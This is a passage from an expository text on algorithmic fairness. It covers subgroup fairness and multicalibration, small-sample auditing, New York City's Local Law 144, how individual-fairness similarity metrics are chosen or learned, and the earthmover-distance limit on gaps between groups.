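The game had mixed success. On an income dataset, it had not settled even after 180,000 rounds. To see whether the Auditor was missing violations, Kearns and colleagues limited the crime data to two protected attributes and checked a grid of 400 subgroups directly. The largest violation fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 after about 1,300 rounds. This is reassuring, but two attributes are far easier to search than 18. Both studies also measured fairness on their training data, so they don't show how the rules would treat new people.

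Němeček and colleagues trained a classifier, searched for the worst subgroup, added a constraint for that subgroup if it exceeded the tolerance, and repeated. One dataset had 56 million possible conjunctions, but no run on any of the five datasets needed constraints for more than 47 subgroups. Accuracy usually fell only modestly. When tested on people outside the training data, rules constrained on conjunctions slightly exceeded the tolerance, mostly by less than half of it. The method is slow and best suited to small models that a person can read.

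### Multicalibration

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues independently proposed a counterpart for scores rather than decisions, called *multicalibration*. It requires scores to be approximately calibrated within every subgroup in a large collection.

Suppose 200 applicants score 0.6 and 120 of them would repay, so the score is calibrated for the 200 as a whole. But 50 of them belong to a subgroup in which 40 (80%) would repay, compared with 80 (53%) of the other 150. The score is too low for the subgroup and too high for everyone else. A lender with a threshold of 0.7 would wrongly reject the subgroup, whose repayment rate is above that threshold.

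A program can correct this by raising the scores of those 50 people to 0.8, then searching for the next subgroup whose scores are wrong. Each search is an agnostic learning problem, like the Auditor's. Unlike the Auditor's penalties, these corrections make the predictions more accurate. Raising the 50 scores reduces the mean squared error in the subgroup by 0.2², or 0.04. Since the error can't fall below zero, the process has to stop after a limited number of sizeable corrections.

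Multicalibration is a subgroup version of sufficiency. Like sufficiency, it does not require equal approval rates or equal error rates, and it doesn't control what a lender does with the scores. In the earlier example with four combinations of race and sex, half of the people in each subgroup have the good outcome. A score of 0.5 for everyone is multicalibrated over those subgroups, but a lender with money for only half of the applicants could still lend only to the black men and the white women.

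### When subgroups are too small

All of these methods have trouble with small samples. Suppose a lender approves 12 of 30 people in a subgroup (40%) and 485 of the other 970 applicants (50%). The observed difference is −10 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.5 × 0.5/970) = 0.091,

and the 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 times that, from −28 to +8 points. The lender may be treating this subgroup very badly or slightly better than everyone else, and the data cannot settle which. Even 10 approvals out of 30 would not quite be enough to establish a disparity. If the lender had 100 times as many applicants with the same approval rates, the interval would run from about −12 to −8 points.

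*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) recommends calculating such an interval for every subgroup instead of comparing every gap with one fixed threshold. When any of the counts is below 30, the researchers switch to a Bayesian estimate, which is more reliable in small samples and gives a similar interval here. They tested models for income and reoffending on 20 random splits of the data. For one small subgroup, a fixed threshold of 10 points flagged a violation in about half of the splits, though the evidence never supported one. In a large subgroup, the same threshold missed a smaller disparity that was statistically clear. Weighting by size did not help, because no single value of γ separated the statistically supported violations from the rest.

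Some subgroups are too small for any result to count as evidence of disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculated that if a rule refuses half of all people, an auditor needs at least nine refusals in a subgroup of ten. If the rule refuses 90%, as many employers do, the subgroup must have at least 35 members, and at that size the rule must refuse all of them.

Training a model to remove disparities that are only noise can do real damage. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes to count only the part of a disparity that sampling error cannot explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. The disparity for the subgroup with 12 approvals out of 30 would count as zero. With nine approvals, the gap would be 20 points, but only about 3 would count. The training method, SAFER, then focuses mostly on disparities supported by enough evidence.

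On a German credit dataset with about 16 training examples per subgroup, almost no disparity was statistically clear, and SAFER left the accuracy of the predictions nearly unchanged. When the researchers removed its noise filter, the method corrected disparities that may not have existed, and prediction error (log loss) rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, no better than giving everyone a 50% chance. Across five datasets, SAFER also had the lowest prediction error among methods that at least halved the measured unfairness, although its lead over the next best method was small on three of the datasets. The comparison somewhat favours SAFER because it uses the measure of unfairness that SAFER was built to reduce.

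A filter like this cannot distinguish a fair result from a lack of data. As *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges, there may never be enough data to prove a real disparity in a small subgroup, and SAFER will then do little to reduce it. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a more general dilemma: measures that combine many unreliable estimates risk becoming nonsensical, but relaxing the standard of fairness so that it can be estimated risks making it morally inadequate.

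### Who chooses the subgroups

Kong objects that the choice of subgroups is political as well as statistical. An auditor who tries to protect every subgroup has to keep splitting them until only individuals remain, and stopping earlier requires deciding which differences matter. Kearns and colleagues stop at large subgroups with a simple structure, for which enough data exist. Kong replies that this repeats the original mistake, because it leaves some people out for reasons unrelated to their need for protection. Discrimination may even be why a subgroup has so few members in the data.

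Kong gives the example of a company where Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees have done well, while Asian men with American citizenship and West Coast degrees have not. A hiring model will learn to prefer the first kind of applicant. An auditor can measure the difference but can't tell from the figures whether it is a coincidence or an injustice that calls for protection. The law isn't a sufficient guide either, since it has only recently begun to protect some characteristics, such as sexual orientation.

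Sometimes the relevant category isn't in the data. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary trans feminine person, who described airport body scanners that require the operator to press a button for "male" or "female". Whichever button the operator presses, the machine is likely to flag part of Costanza-Chock's body as suspicious. Nobody can compare the false alarm rate for nonbinary passengers with the rate for others if the system doesn't record which passengers are nonbinary.

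The statistical reply to Kong is correct that an auditor can't estimate a rate from four people, and pretending otherwise would produce false accusations. But this is a reason to collect more data, combine several years of decisions or read the individual files, not to report that the subgroup passed. An honest auditor would list the subgroups they could not assess and state who decided which attributes to include.

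### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has written some of these choices into law. Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, and the city planned to enforce it from 5 July 2023 (Mobley and Flanagan, 2023, *New York City set to enforce AI law*). Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software.

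The city's rules require figures for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The auditor calculates each category's *impact ratio* by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any category. An employer that hired only black men and white women would have to publish a ratio of zero for black women. The judge in the General Motors case declined to make this comparison.

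The law requires much less than subgroup fairness does. Its list of subgroups is short and fixed, and omits age and disability. The auditor may omit the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, though the summary must still give that category's numbers and explain the omission. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the software, subject to other discrimination laws. The figures also don't account for chance. If an employer rejects 90% of applicants, a category of 25 people could easily have no hires, and therefore an impact ratio of zero, by chance alone.

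In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the agency had found one, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports.

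The agency has since agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale predicted in a client alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City*, that the agency's enforcement in general would become more aggressive, citing a new commissioner and more money and staff. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but not necessarily more thorough ones. Němeček and colleagues, citing a 2025 study of audits under Local Law 144, say that recent bias audits mostly ignore intersections.

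### Why this falls short of individual fairness

As an auditor adds attributes and the subgroups become narrower, subgroup fairness gets closer to a guarantee for each person. But people who share every protected attribute on the auditor's list belong to exactly the same subgroups, however many there are, so the swapping argument still works among them.

The auditor could add income, address and everything else on the application form until no two people match. Each subgroup would then contain one person and have an approval rate of either 0% or 100%, which is too little data to estimate anything. Kearns and colleagues point out that one existing definition of individual fairness amounts to equal error rates for subgroups of one, but that satisfying it requires assumptions about how outcomes depend on people's features. Michael Kim and colleagues proposed a compromise that uses a metric of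 how similar people are. On average, members of two subgroups may be treated differently only in proportion to how much they differ on that metric. This average can still hide an unfair decision about a particular pair of people.

The auditor also cannot include every possible subgroup, because one of them is everyone the rule wrongly rejected. The lender in the earlier district example had 200 applicants and refused 20 who would have repaid. Those 20 are 10% of the applicants, with an approval rate of 0% against 50% overall, so their size-weighted disparity is 0.05. Anyone can draw up such a list once the outcomes are known, so the auditor has to choose the family of subgroups in advance. The audit then doesn't help an applicant who would have repaid but was refused for no good reason, unless the lender also refused enough other people who fit the same description.

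## Deciding which individuals count as similar

Under individual fairness, an applicant whom a lender refused for no good reason can complain that a similar person got the loan, even if nobody else in the applicant's group was harmed. But the complaint depends on the similarity metric d. The condition D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) can't be applied until somebody chooses d, and two defensible choices can lead to opposite verdicts on the same lending rule.

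*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) describes a university that adds points to black applicants' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, because the test may be biased and because these applicants have usually had less access to test preparation. Suppose Ana and Cleo are white and Ben is black. Ana scored 1400, and Ben and Cleo both scored 1250. A "raw" metric divides the difference between two applicants' scores by 300. An "adjusted" metric first adds 150 points to Ben's score.

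The university is considering two rules. The score rule gives Ana a 0.8 chance of admission and Ben and Cleo a 0.3 chance each. The correcting rule gives Ana and Ben a 0.8 chance each and Cleo a 0.3 chance.

| Pair | Raw distance | Adjusted distance | Gap in chances, score rule | Gap in chances, correcting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
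| Ben and Cleo | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

On raw scores, Ben is most like Cleo, so the score rule passes and the correcting rule fails. On adjusted scores, he is most like Ana, so the correcting rule passes and the score rule fails. To satisfy both metrics, the university would have to treat Ben like both Cleo and Ana, which means giving all three the same chance.

The choice of D, the distance between treatments, matters too. Total variation distance is 0.01 between chances of 1% and 2%, and also between chances of 50% and 51%. Dwork and colleagues also consider the logarithm of the largest ratio between two people's probabilities of any outcome, which is 0.69 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. A regulator concerned with rare benefits, where doubling someone's chance matters a great deal, might prefer the ratio measure.

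### Two extreme metrics

Räz uses two extreme cases to show how much depends on d.

If d is zero for every pair, everyone counts as identical, and individual fairness requires D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ 0. Distances are never negative, so D must be zero. If D is zero only for identical treatments, the rule must treat everyone identically. It can approve everyone, refuse everyone or enter everyone in the same lottery.

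Now suppose d is 1 for any two different people. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ 1 = d(x, y) for every rule M. Even a rule that approves only the lender's relatives passes. The proof also assumes that no two people have identical features, since they would then be 0 apart. Detailed data, such as the DNA sequences, fingerprints and photographs of faces that Räz mentions, easily meet this assumption.

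No regulator would propose either metric, but milder versions have similar effects. According to Räz, the key factor is how much weight a metric gives to features that set individuals apart. If a metric adds up differences feature by feature, each extra feature can only increase the distance between people, and so can only loosen the condition. A lender could include each applicant's address, phone brand and time of application, and describe the result as a fuller picture of the person. Anyone judging a metric should therefore ask, for every feature in it, why a difference in that feature would justify different treatment.

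### A public standard

Dwork and colleagues expected the metric to come from outside the organisation that wants the decisions. A regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and it would be public and open to revision. In their advertising example, a trusted network holds people's data and enforces the metric, while the advertiser only states its preferences. Two advertisers can use the same metric of creditworthiness even if one is looking for people with good credit and the other for people with poor credit.

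For this approach to work, an authority must be able to impose a metric, and people must agree on it enough to accept it. Dwork and colleagues point out that some metrics already exist, such as credit scores and the combinations of grades and test scores that colleges use. But organisations designed these metrics to predict or rank, and the researchers admit that a credit score looks more like a measure of quality than of similarity.

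They also suggested starting from AALIM, a cardiology project that finds patients with similar heart sounds, scans and medical reports, although it did not yet provide a suitable metric. Fleisher doubts that such a system would include the moral judgements that a fairness metric needs. A public standard can also spread a mistake. If a regulator adopts credit scores that understate how reliably one group repays loans, every lender that follows the standard may repeat the error.

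### Judgements collected from people

People often recognise unfair treatment without being able to give a formula for it. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes building the metric by questioning an *arbiter*, a fair-minded person who knows the task well. The procedure needs many easy questions, about whether person a is more like b or c, but few hard ones, which require the arbiter to give a distance as a number.

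1. Choose one person, r, as a reference point.
2. Use easy questions to sort everyone by their similarity to r.
3. Ask for the numerical distance from r to the first and last people in the list. If the two numbers differ by more than a chosen error, split the list in half and repeat this step for each half. Otherwise give everyone in that stretch the same distance.
4. Estimate the distance between any two people x and y as |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

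The estimate can't exceed the true distance by more than the chosen error, because of the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). Underestimating is safe, because a rule that satisfies the condition for distances that are too small also satisfies it for the true ones, but the rule may be needlessly strict. For example, if x and y are both 0.5 from r, the procedure puts them 0 apart, when they could be as much as 1 apart. Ilvento therefore repeats the procedure with several reference people and keeps the largest estimate for each pair.

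Sorting 1,000 applicants by their distance from one reference person takes up to about 10,000 easy questions, or nearly 28 hours at ten seconds each. A program can instead learn from a sample and estimate distances for new applicants, provided it can learn to tell whether someone is within a given distance of the reference person. When arbiters agree but no program can learn their judgements, Ilvento suggests that people may need to keep making the decisions.

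The main proofs assume that arbiters are consistent, don't change their minds and agree with one another. Real arbiters will disagree, and for small disagreements Ilvento suggests using the smaller of their distances. Large disagreements are harder to resolve, as the university example shows. Suppose one arbiter uses the raw metric and another uses the adjusted one. The smaller distances put Ben at distance 0 from both Ana and Cleo, so a rule passes only if it gives all three the same chance. The larger distances put every pair 0.5 apart, so both of the university's rules pass. Ilvento recommends that the arbiters discuss such cases. It is also an open question who should appoint the arbiters, and whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them.

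Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, use people's judgements about pairs of individuals instead of a metric. They ask people whether two individuals should be treated equally, whether one should be treated at least as well as the other, or whether neither requirement applies. An algorithm then looks for the most accurate model that violates these judgements by no more than a set amount. Someone can therefore specify that Alice should be at least as likely to get a loan as Bob, without requiring the reverse. A metric cannot express this because the distance between two people is the same in both directions.

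In a trial, 43 undergraduates each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and said whether a model should treat the two equally. They saw each defendant's race, age, sex and criminal record, but not whether the person had reoffended. They asked for equal treatment in 1,432 of 2,150 cases. Enforcing some students' judgements reduced accuracy only a little, while enforcing others' reduced it so much that the program could do no better than mix its most accurate model with random predictions. The number of pairs a student had marked for equal treatment explained only part of this difference. Among students who had marked about 16 pairs, the models' error still varied by nearly 8 percentage points.

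Jung and colleagues warn against drawing policy conclusions from the trial because the algorithm did not affect these students. They suggest asking prison inmates. They also measured the models only on training data. Still, the variation suggests that the choice of judges can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

In *Monotone Individual Fairness*, Bechavod (2024) asks less of the judges, who do not have to state a distance between individuals. They look at decisions as an organisation makes them and report pairs of individuals who seem similar but received very different results. The program combines their reports, for example by majority vote, and adjusts its decision rule. The panel of judges can change from one round to the next.

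The number of violations over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to a constant, so the average per round falls towards zero. It may fall slowly, because the upper bound on the average halves only when the number of rounds grows sixteenfold, and meanwhile the program learns from unfair decisions about real applicants.

### Distances learned from data

A program can also infer a metric from examples. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) presents two methods, FACE and EXPLORE, for doing this before training an individually fair model. Fleisher lists the kinds of data these methods can use, including human feedback, hand-picked groups of similar people, and invented cases that a model should treat like real ones. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision* (2019) compares several learning algorithms on people's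 judgements about predictions of reoffending. Its premise is that people may make these judgements using a metric they could not state.

Suppose recruiters supply pairs of CVs that they consider equally strong, and the paired CVs differ widely in career breaks but hardly at all in relevant experience. A program can infer that the recruiters ignore career breaks and care about experience, and give experience more weight. This assumes that the pairs are representative and that the same weights suit everyone. If the recruiters never paired a woman's CV with a man's, the program has little evidence for comparing women with men.

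Dwork and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They thought machine learning could help define distances within a group, but that comparisons between groups might need human insight. One of their suggestions is to build a metric for the general population first, then match each member of the protected group to a comparable person in that population. This matching still requires the judgements that people are likely to disagree about.

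### Distance in predicted outcome

A lender could instead call two applicants similar if they are equally likely to repay. Räz defines a strict version, *absolute individual fairness*, which requires people with the same distribution of true outcomes to receive the same distribution of predictions. This only constrains predictions for people who have exactly the same probability of repaying, so if no two applicants do, which is likely with detailed data, every rule passes. Benjamin Eva's base rate tracking applies a related idea to group averages.

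A lender never observes a borrower's probability of repaying. Two borrowers may each have a 70% chance, but the lender sees only that one repaid and the other defaulted, so it has to estimate their chances with a model. If the model underestimates women's chances, a similarity metric based on its estimates will place a woman some distance from an equally reliable man and so allow the lender to treat them differently.

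A similarity metric can be unfair even when it relies on accurate predictions. Fleisher imagines a university whose model learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. The model predicts success well because racism at the university and in the job market harms black students' results. A metric based on predicted success would count that harm as a relevant difference between applicants. Fleisher objects similarly to methods that require only that people with more merit do better, because oppression affects who gets the chance to acquire merit.

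### Comparison with an altered copy

An auditor can also compare each person with an imaginary copy who differs only in the protected attribute. Fleisher describes a method of this kind by Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, which requires a model to give the same result when a person's sensitive features change. In the simplest version, the auditor changes "female" to "male" in an applicant's record and runs the model again. The test requires no general similarity metric, only the judgement that the person and the copy are at distance 0. It doesn't limit how the model treats two real applicants who differ in any other way.

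The simple version also fails to detect proxies. A lender that refuses everyone in a mostly black district passes, because changing an applicant's race leaves the address the same. The auditor could also change the address, school and first name, but would then have to decide what a black applicant's white counterpart would have been like. Ben's extra points also fail the test, whatever the reason for them. Fleisher considers this a serious drawback, because individual fairness was supposed to let a rule take protected attributes into account when fairness requires it.

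### Fleisher's four objections

Some advocates treat individual fairness as the definition of fairness and give it priority over group tests. Fleisher gives four arguments against this. The first is that similar people can receive similar treatment and all still have reason to complain. A university that rejects every applicant is individually fair, and so is a risk tool that adds the same unjustified amount to every defendant's score.

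A defender can reply that such treatment is unjust but not unfair. Jung and colleagues recount a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police hit during the protests at Columbia University in the 1960s. He reportedly said that the police treated him unjustly, because he had not provoked them, but not unfairly, because they did the same to everyone else. Fleisher answers that on one influential view justice is fairness, and that a rejected applicant who called the university unfair would not be misusing the word. Even if the defender is right about the word, individual fairness permits conduct that is plainly wrong, so an organisation cannot rely on it alone. Räz adds that rejecting everyone need not discriminate against any group, and that it works against the interests of anyone who has places to fill.

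Another objection is that metrics built from human judgements can be biased. Averaging over many arbiters reduces random error but not a bias they share. If each of 100 arbiters places equally good black and white applicants 0.2 apart, the average distance is still 0.2. Fleisher proposes using group tests as well, since these can reveal a bias that appears only in the totals.

Fleisher knew of no work on learned metrics that explicitly considered implicit bias, but Ilvento's 2019 paper suggests a check. An arbiter decides whether a protected attribute should affect a particular judgement. If not, others judge the same case with that information removed or changed, and a different answer is a warning of possible bias. Ilvento doesn't claim this is a complete solution, and it is probably impossible to remove every sign of race or sex from an application.

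Fleisher's third objection is that the definition is circular. One university's model favours white applicants because they are more likely to succeed in a racist environment, while another's favours black applicants to correct for unequal opportunities. Each model treats similar applicants similarly under some metric. To decide which metric is right, we already need a view about when it is fair to take race into account. Philosophers have long made the same complaint about the Aristotelian principle that like cases should be treated alike.

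Dwork and colleagues accept that the metric contains the moral judgement, and they see an advantage in making that judgement open to dispute and improvement. Ilvento likewise calls disagreement between arbiters "a feature, not a bug", partly because it concerns specific cases, on which people may agree more easily than on hypothetical ones. A defender can also argue that a metric combines many separate judgements and helps people apply them consistently. Fleisher finds this defence promising, but it makes individual fairness a way to apply a view of fairness that people already hold, not a definition of fairness. Räz asks why that view must be expressed as distances, when other formal requirements could also make it explicit.

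The argument that people can openly dispute a public metric works well for metrics they can read. A rejected applicant can challenge a published table of weights, but would find it much harder to challenge distances that a program has learned from thousands of judgements, even if the program is public.

The last objection is that some decisions have no accurate metric. For example, an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are the same. Claire then retakes the SAT and scores 20 points higher. The committee is still undecided, although Claire's application is clearly better than it was.

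Let Alice be the ideal student, and let distance from Alice measure how far an applicant falls short. If indecision means equal distance, then Bridget is as far from Alice as Claire is, both before and after Claire's retake. But the retake moved Claire closer to Alice, so her distance would have to be both unchanged and smaller, which is impossible. Fleisher concludes that the committee's values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them both.

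A natural reply is that a metric can be useful without being exact. A difference of twenty points might change the distance between two applicants by 0.02, and the Lipschitz condition only limits how far their chances may differ. One version of Ilvento's procedure lets arbiters declare a comparison too close to call, though it still assumes that a true distance exists. Another option is to replace numerical distances with a partial ranking, or with judgements about pairs like those Jung and colleagues collected, in which a judge can decline to impose any requirement. Fleisher notes that a ranking constrains treatment less than a metric does, because it doesn't measure how large a difference is.

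Group tests avoid this problem because they need only people's group membership, not a measure of how similar individuals are. Fleisher would keep individual fairness as one tool among several and counts a clear violation of it as evidence of unfairness.

### Testing a trained model

Once someone has chosen a metric, an auditor can test a model against it. A *consistency score* compares each person's result with the results of the people most similar to them:

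consistency = 1 − average of |a person's result − the mean result of their k nearest neighbours|.

The score is easy to calculate, but because it is an average, it can hide serious cases. Suppose a lender refuses 10 of 1,000 applicants, although it approves the five nearest neighbours of each. Each of the ten has a gap of 1. Another 50 applicants are approved but have one of the ten among their own five neighbours, so each has a gap of 0.2. Everyone else matches their neighbours. The gaps add up to 20, an average of 0.02 per applicant, so consistency is 0.98, which looks excellent.

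The score also depends on how the auditor finds the neighbours. In the earlier example of a lender that shut out one district, a metric that gives weight to addresses would tend to match refused applicants with one another, so the score might not reflect the exclusion.

The auditor can avoid the averaging by searching for the worst pair. This means calculating how far the difference in treatment exceeds the distance, D(M(x), M(y)) − d(x, y), for every pair and reporting the largest value. Bechavod's definition of a violation includes a tolerance, so small excesses don't count. A thousand applicants make 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check quickly, but a million make about 500 billion. Checking only a random sample of pairs is likely to miss rare violations. If 10 of the 499,500 pairs violate the condition, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 2% chance of including one.

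A search limited to real applicants can also miss unfairness towards future applicants. In *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) treat the problem as a form of *adversarial attack*, a deliberate search for inputs on which a model does badly. An auditor might start from a real person and look for changes that are small under the metric but make the model perform much worse. The search may produce impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of experience, so someone needs to check the worst cases before drawing conclusions.

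Any such figure comes from a sample, so Maity and colleagues provide confidence intervals for the largest difference in performance between similar people. *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (2020) provides them for an "audit value" that summarises a model's unfairness, and adds a test of whether that value is below a tolerance δ that the auditor chooses.

Suppose the tolerance δ is 0.05 and an auditor estimates the value at 0.12, with a standard error of 0.02. The lower 95% limit is 0.12 − 1.645 × 0.02, or about 0.09, so the auditor can conclude that the model exceeds the tolerance. With less data and a standard error of 0.06, the lower limit would be 0.02, and the test would not reject the model. But the upper limit would be 0.22, so the model might still be very unfair. To certify a model as fair, the auditor needs the upper limit to be below δ. The limits are approximations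 that hold for large samples, and δ is a judgement about how much unfairness to accept.

Dwork and colleagues point out that an auditor can define similarity using information that the model never had. A university's model might be given only grades and test scores, while the auditor also knows which applicants had paid for test preparation. The extra information makes an audit more demanding, but the result still depends on the auditor's choice of metric. An auditor using the raw metric would find nothing wrong with how the score rule treats Ana, Ben and Cleo. Testing another 100,000 applicants might narrow the confidence interval, but it would not show whether Ben should have received the extra 150 points.

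## How much individual fairness limits differences between groups

A lender's rule can satisfy the similarity metric for every pair of applicants and still leave a gap between groups. This happened when the lender with 30 past applicants approved each one with a probability equal to their score.

Dwork and colleagues showed that an individually fair rule can't produce a gap in approval rates between two groups larger than the *earthmover distance* between them, also called the Wasserstein distance. If you picture each group as a pile of earth spread over the range of possible applicants, this is the least average distance you would have to move the earth to turn one pile into the other. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair rule produces a gap exactly equal to this distance.

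### The matching argument

If every member of group a is matched with a member of group b, the Lipschitz condition allows the two people in each pair to differ in their chances of approval by at most the distance between them. The gap between the groups' approval rates is the average of these differences, so it can't exceed the average distance within pairs. This holds for any matching, so the tightest limit is the smallest average distance that any matching gives, which is called the earthmover distance.

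If the groups differ in size, we match fractions of people. Let m(x) be person x's chance of approval, and let h(x, y) be the share of the matching that joins x in group a to y in group b. Then

approval rate in a − approval rate in b = Σ h(x, y) × [m(x) − m(y)] ≤ Σ h(x, y) × d(x, y).

Suppose applicants come in two types, lower and higher. Two people of the same type are 0 apart, and two people of different types are 0.5 apart. In group a, 40% of people are lower, compared with 60% in group b, and the rest are higher. We can match 40% of each group as lower with lower and another 40% as higher with higher, all at distance 0. The remaining 20% of group a are all higher and the remaining 20% of group b are all lower, so they are matched at distance 0.5. The earthmover distance is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

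No individually fair rule can therefore produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points here. One rule that reaches this limit approves the lower type with probability 0.25 and the higher type with probability 0.75. It approves 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 55% of group a and 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 45% of group b.

The lender with 30 applicants also had the largest gap in approval rates that individual fairness allowed. A third of each group had to be matched with people whose scores were 0.6 away, which gives an earthmover distance of 0.20. The approval rates were 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

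### Why some rule always reaches the limit

Dwork and colleagues prove that a rule can always reach that limit, which the matching argument doesn't show. Their proof uses linear programming, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Every such problem has a partner, called its dual, and if a best solution exists, the two problems have the same best value.

1. Look for the rule with the largest gap. Let S(x) and T(x) be the shares of groups a and b who have the features x. The task is to choose chances m(x) that maximise Σ [S(x) − T(x)] × m(x), subject to m(x) − m(y) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair and 0 ≤ m(x) ≤ 1.
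2. Drop the requirement that m(x) be at most 1. If no distance exceeds 1, this makes no difference. Subtracting the same amount from everyone's chance leaves the gap unchanged, so we can lower all the chances until the smallest is 0. Everybody is within 1 of that person, so nobody's chance is above 1.
3. Write down the dual. It has a non-negative variable h(x, y) for each constraint on a pair. The task is now to minimise Σ h(x, y) × d(x, y), on the condition that the amount leaving each x, minus the amount arriving, is at least S(x) − T(x).
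4. This is the problem of moving earth from group a's distribution to group b's as cheaply as possible. Stopping on the way never saves anything, because of the triangle inequality, so the lowest cost is the earthmover distance.

The largest gap therefore equals the smallest distance any matching can achieve. This helps in checking a solution, because if a rule and a matching both give 0.10, as in the example, neither can be improved.

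Without the assumption about distances, the earthmover distance can exceed the largest possible gap. If the two types were 2 apart instead of 0.5, the earthmover distance would be 0.4, but the largest possible gap would be 0.2 because two people's chances of approval can't differ by more than 1.

The same limit applies when there are more than two possible decisions. Suppose a lender offers several interest rates. We can divide the rates into those more common in group a and those more common in group b, then treat this division as a yes-or-no decision, to which the theorem applies.

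The limit still holds under the ratio measure of treatment, which compares the logarithms of people's chances, but it may be higher than the largest gap that can occur. In the example with two types, the ratio measure lets the chances be no further apart than about 0.62 and 0.38, so the largest gap between the groups is about 5 percentage points instead of 10. Dwork and colleagues left open whether an exact formula exists for the ratio measure.

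### Which groups the metric protects

If two groups have nearly the same distribution under the metric, the earthmover distance between them is close to zero, and any individually fair rule comes close to independence. This applies to any two groups, including ones that no auditor thought of testing. In the example of the lender that shut out one district, suppose the metric ignores addresses, and applicants in the district have the same distribution of incomes, debts and payment histories as the rest of their group. The earthmover distance is then zero, so an individually fair lender would have to approve both sets of people at the same rate. This is an advantage over a subgroup audit, which would have to search thousands of subgroups to find the district.

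*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) shows a similar result for accuracy. If a model satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and the two groups are close in earthmover distance and have similar outcomes, its predictions are about equally accurate for both. Outcomes matter because if two groups submit identical applications but one repays more often, identical predictions will be wrong by different amounts.

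The guarantee weakens as the distance between the groups grows. A distance of 0.02 allows a gap of 2 percentage points, and a distance of 0.4 allows one of 40. Räz considers two extreme metrics. One treats everyone as identical and allows no gap. The other puts everyone 1 apart and allows any gap if no two people have the same features. Even a small distance may allow a large relative disparity, because the theorem limits the difference between two rates and not their ratio. If an employer hires 3% of one group and 1% of another, the gap is 2 percentage points, but the second group's rate is a third of the first's, far below the 80% that American federal guidelines use as a warning sign.

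The theorem concerns the worst individually fair rule, so other individually fair rules may still treat two very different groups equally. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, take it to mean that the two kinds of fairness cannot both hold when groups have very different features. But giving everyone the same chance satisfies both requirements however different the groups are, and a more useful rule might too. Suppose two groups have the same distribution of incomes but very different savings, and the metric counts both income and savings. A lender that looks only at income can approve both groups equally often. When the earthmover distance is large, the theorem no longer guarantees similar approval rates, so the lender has to check the rates of the rule it actually uses.

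### Scores and thresholds

Organisations often apply individual fairness to a score and then make decisions with a threshold. As Räz also notes, those decisions can violate individual fairness. The gap in approval rates can then be far larger than the earthmover distance between the groups. Suppose everyone in group a scores 0.51 and everyone in group b scores 0.49. The earthmover distance between the groups' scores is 0.02, but a threshold of 0.5 approves all of group a and none of group b.

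This holds beyond the example. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues note in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that if people's features vary continuously, with no gaps in the population, a yes-or-no rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition only if it gives everyone the same answer. The theorem's limit on approval rates therefore protects people only if the lender actually decides by lot, with probabilities that change gradually from one applicant to the next.

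*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2020) shows that the earthmover distance between two groups' scores equals the gap in their approval rates averaged over all possible thresholds. In the example, the gap is 100 percentage points for thresholds between 0.49 and 0.51 and zero for all others, so the average gap is 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

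The researchers, who work at the lender Discover Financial Services, prefer this average because financial firms usually build a score before anyone has chosen a threshold. That makes sense for comparing models during development. Once the lender has settled on a threshold, though, it should check the approval rates there, since only that threshold affects the applicants in group b.

### Producing a gap on purpose

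Someone who wants to harm a group can exploit the differences between groups that the theorem allows. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertiser who does this without breaking the Lipschitz condition. Suppose a population of 1,000 people includes a minority of 100. A metric based on credit scores divides everyone into two clusters at distance 1 from each other, and the lower cluster contains 90 members of the minority and 90 of the majority. The advertiser offers the higher cluster better loans, which seems reasonable.

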